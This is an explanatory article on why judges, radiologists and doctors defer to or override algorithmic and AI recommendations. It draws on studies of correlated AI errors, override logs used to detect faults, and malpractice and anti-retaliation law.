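*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches without review of line calls with 589 that had it. Among balls that landed less than 20 millimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called about 25 per cent in without review, and the share was 8.6 percentage points higher with it. Among balls equally close to the line on the inside, the share wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower with review. Officials didn't become less accurate overall, but they seem to have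 shifted towards the mistake that was less trouble to correct.

The same thing happened within matches. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials were more likely to call later close balls in. This shift was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call, so being challenged does not fully explain it.

The comparison between tournaments is less reliable, because most of the matches without review came earlier. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also can't tell embarrassment from learning, since an umpire who sees a replay may learn from it that they have been calling balls out too readily.

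The tennis results make part of Albright's explanation more believable. If professionals move towards the error that causes them less trouble, judges should be more lenient when a recommendation reduces the trouble that a lenient error causes them. But Hawk-Eye exposed umpires' mistakes and never gave them an excuse, so the tennis results can't show that a recommendation protects judges from blame.

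### What judges' overrides are worth

Whether deference does any harm depends partly on what judges would have done otherwise. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this in a large mid-Atlantic city whose bail judges often overrode an algorithm. A strict judge will see fewer released defendants get into trouble, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they asked whether the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved better than the 80 the judge chose.

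Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. This could be because the less able judges were imitating the able ones, as in Weitzner's model, or because they sincerely but wrongly believed their overrides were right.

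The less skilled judges also overreacted to bad news. After a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they detained more people who were plainly low risk. Angelova and colleagues see this as a failure to ignore irrelevant information. Albright points out that it could also be fear of blame, since a violent crime in the news makes the next lenient mistake riskier for the judge.

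These findings suggest that for most judges, suppressing a doubt about the algorithm's ranking of defendants probably does very little harm and may improve decisions. The harm comes when the minority whose doubts are well founded suppress them too. In a survey, these better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm took into account. Pressure to conform would discourage both groups from acting on their doubts unless the better judges cared less about blame, and there is no particular reason to think they do.

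### Cover can correct an existing bias

Deference in Kentucky made judges more lenient. The motive could still have been self-protection, because judges already had a reason to be harsh, as mistaken severity is harder to notice than mistaken leniency. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. No newspaper could have proved that the detention was a mistake, even if it was.

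In the earlier example, suppose that setting money bail only when the risk exceeds 20 per cent would best serve the public interest. A judge worried about blame uses a threshold of 10 per cent. A recommendation that halves the blame for lenient mistakes raises the judge's threshold to 20 per cent, so concern for reputation leads to the right decision. If the state had instead recommended money bail for everyone above 5 per cent, the same concern could have made an overcautious judge even harsher.

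McLaughlin and Spiess reach a gloomier conclusion because they assume that the judge and the algorithm's designer want the same thing. An added penalty for overriding the algorithm can then only do harm, because it keeps the judge from using private knowledge of the case. The penalty matters most when the right decision is uncertain, and it can even make decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding recommendations when the algorithm is uncertain may lead to better decisions. If judges start out more cautious than the designer wants, as Kentucky's legislature apparently believed, pushing them toward the recommendation can help.

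Some of the judges who became more lenient may have agreed with the recommendation rather than deferred to it defensively. They may have always thought a first-time defendant should be released but been afraid to say so, and the recommendation made it safer to act on that opinion. Other judges may have thought money bail was necessary but dropped it because the state had advised them to. Albright's data show only what judges decided, not how many belonged to each group.

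More lenient decisions don't necessarily mean fewer people in jail either. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed recommendations. A 50 per cent rise in leniency is compatible with this if many of the defendants who benefited would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. They would still have saved money, but the jail population would have fallen by less than the rise in leniency suggests.

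### Why judges might expect cover that the public doesn't give

If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges expected an algorithm-based recommendation to reduce their blame, but the people Ozer and colleagues surveyed did not blame the judge any less when there was one. The judges may have been wrong. Few lenient decisions end in a notorious crime, so a judge has little chance to learn how much protection a recommendation provides.

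Judges may also worry less about the general public than about an election opponent, a local newspaper or colleagues. Albright mentions a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. The district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment. An opponent can use an ignored warning in a campaign even if most voters would have blamed the official anyway. The case suggests that overriding an assessment can be risky for an official, though not that following it is safe. A judge would still have a reason to follow the assessment if that were safer than overriding it.

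The source of the recommendation probably matters too. Kentucky's judges could point to a statute passed by elected legislators, while the judge in the survey could point only to an algorithm. People who think a judge shouldn't hand a decision to a machine may be more forgiving of one who followed the law. A doctor using a commercial AI product is more like the judge in the survey, so the Kentucky result may overstate how much protection from blame doctors expect.

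A court could test the cover theory by giving every judge the same recommendations and randomly choosing which ones appear in the public record. Respect for the law, saved effort and a private attachment to the default would affect both groups of cases. If judges followed the public recommendations more often than the confidential ones, the difference would have to come from what they expected other people to think.

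## What happens to an AI's errors when many professionals face these incentives?

Nine in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court that looked only at individual decisions might therefore prefer its judges to follow the algorithm every time. But overrides also inform everyone else who uses the same system. One override is weak evidence of an error, since the professional may be the one who is wrong. If radiologists in ten hospitals keep rejecting an AI's answer on the same kind of scan, though, the AI may have a fault that no hospital could have noticed alone.

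### A class of scans that the AI always gets wrong

Weitzner's model has only one worker, so applying it to a group extends the theory. As before, half of the radiologists are able and read 90 per cent of scans correctly, the other half read 60 per cent correctly, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. In this extension, the AI always misreads a small class of scans, perhaps because they show a disease missing from its training data. Nobody knows that this class exists, so radiologists treat these scans like any others, and they read them just as accurately.

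On an ordinary scan, a radiologist disagrees with the AI when exactly one of them is right. Able radiologists disagree with it on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent of these scans, and less able ones on 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44 per cent. On a scan from the special class, radiologists disagree with the AI whenever they are right, which is 90 per cent of the time for able radiologists and 60 per cent for less able ones. The override rate depends on how many of these disagreements they act on.

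| How radiologists behave | Override rate on ordinary scans | Override rate on scans the AI always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their own reading | (26 + 44) / 2 = 35% | (90 + 60) / 2 = 75% |
| Everyone copies the AI | 0% | 0% |
| Excess overriding: the less able act on 55% of disagreements | (26 + 0.55 × 44) / 2 = 25% | (90 + 0.55 × 60) / 2 = 62% |
| Efficient use: only the able override | 26 / 2 = 13% | 90 / 2 = 45% |

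These rates are calculated from the example's assumptions, not measured in a hospital. When everyone copies the AI, radiologists override it no more often on the special class than on ordinary scans. In the other three cases, they override it more than twice as often on the special class.

Every override in the special class is correct, so the last column also gives the share of those scans that the department gets right. In the earlier comparison, excess overriding was slightly less accurate than copying, at 79.5 per cent against 80. It becomes more accurate than copying if the special class makes up more than about 1 per cent of all scans, because a department that copies gets all of those scans wrong.

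A single hospital would struggle to spot the fault. Suppose it sees four scans from the special class in a year, and its radiologists override the AI on three. At the ordinary override rate of 25 per cent, three or more overrides out of four would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. A hospital that tracked 200 kinds of scan would therefore expect about ten false alarms. Ten such hospitals together would have 40 scans from the class and about 25 overrides. They would expect only ten at the ordinary rate, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

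Overriding the AI for show makes the department less accurate without making the fault easier to find. Over 40 scans, the number of overrides would be about 5.3 standard deviations above the ordinary level with excess overriding, compared with 6.0 with efficient use.

Even overrides made for show carry some information, because radiologists choose when to make them. Weitzner proves that in this equilibrium less skilled workers never override the AI when they agree with it, because an override is less risky when their own signal supports it. If they instead overrode the same number of scans at random, their overrides would carry no information, but the able radiologists would still raise the override rate on the special class to about 57 per cent.

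Readers who know the incentives in a forecasting contest can work out what a forecaster actually believes from an exaggerated forecast. Nobody can interpret a single override of an AI recommendation this way, because it may come from an able radiologist or from a less able one trying to look able. But a hospital can make a similar adjustment to the override rates of a large group of radiologists.

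Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when managers decide one after another and see the earlier decisions, reputational herding is certain to begin eventually. From then on, managers copy earlier decisions, so observers learn nothing from new ones. In a hospital, people might also mistake a thousand signatures that agree with the AI for a thousand successful checks, even if the signatures add no evidence beyond the AI's own answers.

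### Human errors overlap with the AI's

The calculation assumes that radiologists do as well on cases that are hard for the AI as on any others. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this broadly in *Beyond AI advice*. They combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For cases where one person's unaided judgment differed from the AI's, they checked what a second unaided person had decided.

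The second person agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If human errors were independent of the AI's, the two figures would be about the same.

This overlap would make a shared fault much harder to find. People in these datasets disagreed with the AI in about 33 per cent of cases overall. Suppose that, in a class of cases the AI always got wrong, they disagreed 47 per cent of the time instead of the 75 per cent in the example. Even if everyone reported honestly, it would take more than 300 cases, instead of 40, to produce an equally clear signal.

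*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a hospital experiment. The researchers taught 336 medical trainees in China to classify lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant. Each trainee then read 30 scans, of which the AI classified 25 correctly. Trainees who had the AI's help only at this stage gave a different answer from the AI on 23 per cent of the scans it got right and 67 per cent of those it got wrong, so its mistakes would have stood out clearly in a record of these decisions. But the AI made only five mistakes, and the researchers had warned the trainees that it could be wrong.

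The trainees' own mistakes also became less alike when the AI helped them read the scans. He and his colleagues grouped the trainees into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority vote. Without AI, the committees were 5.1 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. This shortfall fell to 2.3 points when trainees had the AI's help while reading the scans, but rose to 6.4 points when they had it only during the earlier training, perhaps because they had all learned from the AI's notes on the same ten cases.

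AI advice therefore doesn't always make people's judgments more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether the crowd's forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus moved towards the predictions of AI models after ChatGPT launched, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. They did, but movement towards the correct answer explained most of the shift, and the rest was not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users as a group were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer.

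### A second AI may have the same blind spot

A hospital that checks its AI against another company's will find fewer faults if the two systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As AI improves, it may make fewer mistakes, but a second AI may be less likely to expose those that remain.

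Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the overlap in rejections is error.

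Voting among models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Some of the right answers that were outvoted were probably lucky guesses, but others may have been well-founded dissent.

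Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. The three models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the errors of newer models to overlap less.

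These were all language models, but the image-recognition networks in the skin study described earlier also shared mistakes. Two hospitals that buy AIs from different suppliers may therefore encounter some of the same errors. That makes each AI less useful as a check on the other, but it also means the hospitals could learn from each other's overrides.

### What organisations can learn from override records

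A child-welfare agency's tool miscalculated some of the risk scores it showed to workers deciding which calls to investigate, which created a natural test of whether overrides point to real errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were more likely to pursue a case whose score was too low than other cases with the same displayed score, so their decisions contained evidence of the fault. The pattern was much weaker when scores were too high, except among the very highest. Workers may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of investigating needlessly, or they may have had less information to rule danger out.

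Hospitals have begun to analyse overrides systematically, at least for simpler software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 pop-up alerts in the Mayo Clinic's electronic records. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The override rate for the other alerts was still about 75 per cent, so a high rate alone was weak evidence that an alert was malfunctioning.

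Sudden changes were more useful. Overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The team found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews linked the rise to the end of universal masking and showed that the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought the matter was outside their job. The team could spot the rise from the records but needed the interviews to explain it.

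Reviewing an AI's errors together can reveal a pattern that nobody sees in individual cases. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It often failed to produce an outline, and the staff who investigated each failure thought it was unique. An annual review of all the failures traced them to the large images and thin slices that a new type of scanner often produced.

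Those failures were obvious because the algorithm produced nothing. A plausible but wrong answer appears in the hospital's records only if someone rejects or corrects it and the hospital records that. Radiologists formally accept or reject the output of only four of the clinic's 17 algorithms, although specialists correct the output of four others. The records can also be misleading. An unexpected spike in one algorithm's figures came from one new user who had been clicking on the wrong results.

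Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that tracks these decisions for chest X-ray AI at two NHS trusts. Some of them work for the company that makes it. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 old X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 71 per cent in the first session to 83 per cent in the last, as estimated from the study's statistical model.

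Nobody had established the correct answers, so Luis and colleagues can't tell whether these readers had learned to trust a good AI or had stopped checking it. Either way, rising agreement leaves fewer overrides to analyse. The trial also lost some of the second trust's other monitoring data because the system kept them for only 30 days, and a missed tumour can take far longer than that to be discovered.

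A lack of overrides is particularly hard to interpret. If nobody overrides the AI on some class of scans, the radiologists may have missed the same lesions as the AI, or they may have seen them and copied the AI anyway. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) shows that a public record of two people's decisions can hide the difference between shared errors and copying. A record of what each person thought before seeing the other's answer would show which had happened.

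### Finding out who was right

A cluster of overrides shows that radiologists disagree with the AI, but they might share a misconception that the AI has avoided. To find out whether the AI is wrong, a hospital has to check what happened to at least some of the patients, though it may not need many. With excess overriding, the AI is wrong in about 49 per cent of the ordinary cases in which radiologists override it. If a hospital followed up ten of these ordinary cases, the probability that the AI had been wrong in all ten would be less than one in 1,000, so finding this in a cluster would suggest that the AI is unusually error-prone on those scans.

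Even when every radiologist copies the AI, its false alarms leave evidence because patients who are called back get tested. But a copied clearance produces neither an override nor a test result. If the AI consistently misses one kind of tumour and every radiologist signs off on its clearances, the hospital may not learn of the fault until patients return with symptoms.

Full automation removes overrides as completely as copying does. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can't audit discrepancies between radiologists and an AI if the AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of those X-rays as a check. With automation, everyone at least knows that no radiologist has looked at the rest, whereas radiologists who copy the AI still sign the reports, which suggests that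 someone has checked every scan.

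## Which rules would make honest disagreement safer?

A rule that protects people who override an AI in good faith can also encourage people who override it for show. In the extension of Almog's model, the penalty for visible reliance and the extra penalty for being wrong alone could cancel out. Workers then overrode the AI only when they were more than 85 per cent sure, which was the most accurate policy. If a new law removed only the extra penalty for being wrong alone, that threshold would fall to 49 per cent and workers would override far too often. If employers removed only the penalty for reliance, it would rise to 96 per cent. Removing both penalties would leave it at 85 per cent.

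### Hiding the AI's answer from the evaluator

Workers can override the AI to impress their employer only if the employer can see the override. Weitzner therefore considers letting workers see the AI's answer while hiding it from their employer. In the example of radiologists who know their own skill, the able are right 90 per cent of the time, the less able 60 per cent and the AI 80 per cent. Suppose the head of department sees only the report and the eventual truth, and expects the AI to be used efficiently. The head then puts the chance that a radiologist is able at 53 per cent after a correct report and 33 per cent after a mistake, so every radiologist wants to be right. The less able follow the AI, the able report what they see, and accuracy rises from 79.5 per cent to the efficient level of 85 per cent.

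Hiding the AI's answer from the evaluator also weakens one motive for copying it. When able radiologists shared some of the AI's errors, copying was worth 0.25 more than overriding, mostly because a mistake looked excusable if the AI had made it too. An evaluator who can't see the AI's answer can't excuse a mistake on those grounds, and the gap shrinks to about 0.06. Some gap remains because radiologists who don't know their own skill still gain by choosing the answer more likely to be right.

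Almog's Upwork experiment tested something close to this proposal. Workers were more accurate when the specialist couldn't see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. But nobody could blame those workers for a particular mistake, so the experiment is evidence about people overriding the AI to make a good impression, not about people deferring to it for fear of blame.

Weitzner doubts that employers could keep the AI's answer hidden. The people who maintain the system need to see its output, and an employer who had promised not to look would be tempted to break that promise, because comparing workers with the AI reveals who is skilled. The law is another obstacle. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep their automatically generated logs for at least six months.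 A patient's lawyer may therefore obtain the AI's answer even if the head of department never saw it.

A hospital could still give override logs without names to the team looking for faults in the AI, and show the manager who decides on promotions only each radiologist's accuracy. This would preserve what overrides reveal about the AI, but only if radiologists believed the manager wouldn't look at the logs.

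### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's

Asking radiologists to record a reading before they see the AI's works well against copying, at least in theory. In the copying example, radiologists hid their doubts because the AI's clearance had made "clear" the safer answer. Before the AI answers, a lesion is equally likely to be present or absent, so neither answer is safer and radiologists can report what they see. Once their reading is on record, they can't hide it by copying the AI. The final decision then reveals nothing more about their skill, so they are free to do what is best for the patient.

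This works less well in screening. Most screening scans are clear, so "clear" is the safer answer before anyone looks at the scan, and radiologists may not report weak suspicions even in their first reading.

Recording people's first answers before they see the AI's doesn't stop those who know their own skill from overriding the AI for show, because they can still signal confidence by sticking to their first answer when the AI disagrees. The Upwork workers all gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, and visibility still made them less willing to switch.

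Weitzner also considers a manager who collects the worker's opinion before revealing the AI's answer, and then makes the final decision. Workers report honestly, but the manager can't tell which of them are skilled, and so always sides with whichever source is more accurate on average. In the example, the AI is more accurate, so the manager ignores the radiologists' readings and the department gets 80 per cent of scans right.

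A better use of the first reading might be to trigger a second opinion automatically when it disagrees with the AI. Berz suggests escalating high-stakes conflicts to human review, particularly when the AI reports low confidence. A department could instead send every mismatch to another radiologist, who would cast the deciding vote without seeing either answer. The first radiologist then couldn't show off by overriding the AI and wouldn't have a decision to defend. If all errors were independent and each radiologist were right 75 per cent of the time, the department would get 86 per cent of scans right, but would have to read 35 per cent of them twice. The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to find the AI's hard cases hard too.

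The first reading could also become evidence in court. If a radiologist writes "lesion" but then accepts the AI's all-clear, and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record proves that the radiologist saw the lesion. That risk would discourage defensive deference, but it might also make radiologists stick to weak suspicions. The mock jurors were kinder to a radiologist who had read the scan twice, but that radiologist had missed the bleed both times, so their verdicts don't show how they would treat one who had changed their mind.

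### Scoring many cases instead of one mistake

Overriding the AI for show matters less once an employer knows how good each worker is, and how soon that happens depends on how workers use the AI. If radiologists read scans without it, 20 scans with known outcomes per radiologist would be enough to classify about 95 per cent of them correctly as able or less able. If the less able sensibly followed a hidden AI, their accuracy would rise to 80 per cent, and the hospital would need roughly 130 scans per radiologist to tell them apart from the able. The hospital would also have to follow up a sample of cleared scans, because otherwise missed lesions would never count against anyone.

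A simple accuracy score would still reward a radiologist for clearing a scan with a 43 per cent chance of a lesion, because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. If the hospital instead deducted 20 points for a miss and one for a false alarm, the radiologist would lose an expected 8.6 points by clearing the scan and about 0.6 by calling the patient back.

The same score discourages less able radiologists from dismissing the AI's alarms. When the AI flags a lesion that they can't see, there is a 73 per cent chance that the lesion is real, so they would lose about 14.5 points on average by dismissing the alarm and about 0.3 by following it. A weighted score could therefore reduce both failures if the weights were roughly right and careers depended on the score. That conclusion rests on these calculations, since the Upwork experiment tested only an unweighted score. A hospital's score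 also can't bind a court, which judges the single case that went wrong.

### Paying people who disagree and prove right

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Nobody finds out whether safe advice was right, so it leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. Risky advice, if the organisation carries it out, visibly succeeds or fails. The model doesn't include AI, but the expert's choice resembles that of a radiologist who doubts an AI's all-clear, since a needless callback is more readily discovered than a missed lesion.

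The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

loss / (gain + bonus + loss),

where the loss and gain are the changes in reputation after a failure and a success, and the bonus is an extra reward for success alone. Suppose the head of department expects able radiologists' overrides to be right 90 per cent of the time and less able ones' 60 per cent. The table measures everything in percentage points of reputation.

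| Reputation before the override | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed, no bonus | Confidence needed, bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 14 | 66% | 34% |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 6 | 30 | 84% | 54% |

Radiologists with a high reputation need the most confidence, because a success barely changes the department's opinion of them, while a failure comes as a surprise. Lukyanov and Vlasova also mention that organisations act on senior people's advice more often, which makes those people's failures more visible. In their formula, however, it makes successes more visible by the same amount, so the two effects cancel out.

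The result depends on failures hurting more, relative to how much successes help, as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the pattern can reverse if successes become more revealing instead. Most of the finance studies found that people with established reputations were bolder, which seems to contradict the model. But forecasters can't choose an option that nobody will check, so the model may still describe senior doctors better than it describes analysts.

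The formula also assumes that the gain and loss are fixed. A head of department who knew that radiologists overrode only when they were 75 per cent sure would expect most overrides to succeed, and so would be less impressed by a success and more troubled by a failure. Radiologists would then need to be even more confident before overriding, so the bonus might have to be larger than the one in the table. It would also have to be larger for people who care more about their reputation. If the gain and loss mattered twice as much to the radiologist in the middle row, a bonus of 20 would lower the threshold only to 60 per cent.

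A bonus for successful overrides reduces excessive caution but encourages more overriding for show. In Weitzner's model, less able radiologists follow the AI in 45 per cent of disagreements. A bonus of 20 points for each successful override would cut that to about 33 per cent and lower the department's accuracy from 79.5 to 78.3 per cent. If the hospital instead gave 20 points for any correct report, including one that agreed with the AI, these radiologists would follow the AI in about 60 per cent of disagreements and accuracy would rise to 81 per cent. But that reward would also encourage cautious radiologists to sign off scans they doubt, unless it took account of how much harm each error does.

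Hospitals could also require a committee to approve overrides. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, this doesn't change how confident experts must be before they speak up, because it reduces the possible gain and loss by the same proportion. The only effects are that the organisation acts on fewer of their recommendations and learns more slowly which experts are good. In practice, the extra work would probably discourage some overrides too.

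Weitzner considers a more drastic remedy, a long-term salary that doesn't depend on performance. Workers would have no reason to impress anyone, but the job might attract mainly less able people, and able workers could leave for a better offer. A fixed salary also wouldn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. Both sets of pay proposals rest on theoretical models alone, and Lukyanov and Vlasova leave testing theirs to future work.

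### What the standard of care rewards

In malpractice law, the standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same speciality would do with the resources available. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this standard to eight scenarios in which doctors used AI. The scenarios varied in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right and whether the doctor followed it. AuntMinnie reports that they concluded doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care and the patient was injured. Doctors were therefore safest using AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

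An AI that only confirms ordinary practice can't improve on it. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), Gerke nonetheless described using AI to confirm ordinary practice as the safest use, but thought jurors might come to see following an AI as reasonable even when its advice departed from the traditional standard.

One response would be to make the AI's recommendation the new standard. Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* compares the two approaches in a model of a doctor choosing between a standard and an unusual treatment.

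| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Liable for harm if the AI enforces current practice | Liable for harm if the AI sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Standard | No | No |
| Standard treatment | Unusual | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Standard | No | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Unusual | Yes | No |

The table simplifies current law slightly. Dai and Singh note that courts can already treat the AI's advice as evidence, so a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation should face less liability than one who chose the same treatment without AI advice.

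Neither approach makes honest disagreement safe. Under current practice, doctors who cared only about liability would give the standard treatment, whatever the AI recommended. If the AI set the standard, they would follow it every time, even if they were 99 per cent sure that it was wrong, because following it would carry no legal risk. That would stop doctors from overriding the AI for show, but only because every override would put them at legal risk.

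Doctors can also avoid the problem by not consulting the AI, a choice Dai and Singh analyze at length. A doctor who is almost certain what to do may use the AI simply because insurers pay for it, since it will probably agree. A doctor who is less certain may avoid it, because its answer could turn a defensible decision into a liability. A more accurate AI can increase this avoidance by raising the expected liability of a doctor who consults it and then ignores its answer. Under both approaches, doctors overuse the AI for some patients and underuse it for others, and neither approach is better for all patients.

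Dai and Singh also find that doctors overuse AI less if insurers pay for it only when the doctor follows its recommendation. But such a rule could also increase defensive deference, because every override would mean losing that payment. These results come from a model, and real juries may not apply either approach strictly. The mock jurors who judged the chemotherapy dose gave weight to both custom and the AI's advice.

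### When should a doctor have to explain an override?

Berz argues that, in English law, declining to follow an AI that is more accurate than the average doctor isn't automatically negligent. Under a 1957 case, *Bolam*, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Since a 1997 case, *Bolitho*, that opinion must also stand up to logic. Negligence therefore depends on whether the decision was reasonable, which accuracy statistics alone can't establish. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question, and may do badly on patients who were rare in its training data.

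In the running example, the AI beats the average radiologist, yet able radiologists who disagree with it are right 69 per cent of the time. A court that treated every failed override as negligence would deter the radiologists whose overrides are most valuable. But less able radiologists could also claim any protection for failed overrides, although they are right in only 27 per cent of their disagreements with the AI.

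Berz would expect doctors to justify departing from an AI's advice only if regulators have approved the tool, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation, and it has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. Even then, the doctor would have to give a reasoned explanation, but overriding the advice would not be negligent in itself. Following the advice could be negligent if it contradicted other clinical evidence and the doctor didn't investigate.

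Asking doctors for their reasons seems a better basis for honest disagreement than either of Dai and Singh's schemes, because a doctor with good reasons can defend either following the AI or overriding it. It is less helpful to a radiologist with a faint suspicion that is hard to put into words. Berz says that "mere unease" wouldn't justify refusing to use an endorsed tool, and a court that took the same view of overrides would discourage many weak but useful doubts. Asking for reasons also wouldn't do much to stop overriding for show, since less able radiologists do see something different from the AI and can describe it.

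Record-keeping rules could at least apply equally whether a doctor follows or overrides the AI, instead of adding work only for overrides. Berz recommends recording how the doctor interpreted the AI's answer, whether they accepted, modified or rejected it. Requiring one sentence of reasoning in every case would remove most of the difference in effort, although busy doctors might soon paste in the same sentence each time.

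Missing records can count against a hospital in court. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, by contrast, the court refused to treat a missing call log the same way because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that as the law requires more logging of AI systems, hospitals will find it harder to benefit from gaps in their records. This is an interpretation of existing cases, and it is not yet clear whether judges will adopt it.

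### Laws that protect overrides

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Markey and Blumenthal, aims to protect health professionals' independent judgment when they override AI. The Senate referred it to a committee in October 2025. The bill's stated purpose doesn't cover relying on AI, so it addresses only one of the two penalties in Almog's model.

A California bill, AB 2575, is more balanced. As the California Legislature describes one version, employers couldn't retaliate against workers who provide patient care solely for overriding the software's output or relying on it. Hospitals would have to tell these workers that they may override the output when their professional judgment requires it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would also prevent companies that are sued from escaping liability by arguing that the health worker's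 failure to override the AI was the real cause of the harm.

Nurses' and labour groups supported the bill, while the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed it. The union National Nurses United reports that the bill passed the legislature. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Governor Newsom signed a package of AI laws at the end of September 2026, including limits on how the technology can override workers.

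Restricting the companies' defence should make them share more of the legal responsibility, but it might not reduce the blame on the clinician. In the experiment with the judge, people blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override their output. This ensures that a doctor can disagree with the AI, but it does not protect the doctor's career if they do.

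Bans on retaliation go further, but the word "solely" in the California bill lets employers cite another reason, such as slow work. Retaliation is also much easier to prove when a hospital dismisses a nurse for an override than when a head of department thinks slightly less of a radiologist and promotes someone else. Most of the pressure in the reputational models comes from such changes of opinion, so these laws are likely to do more for clinicians who fear open punishment than for those who worry about looking less able.
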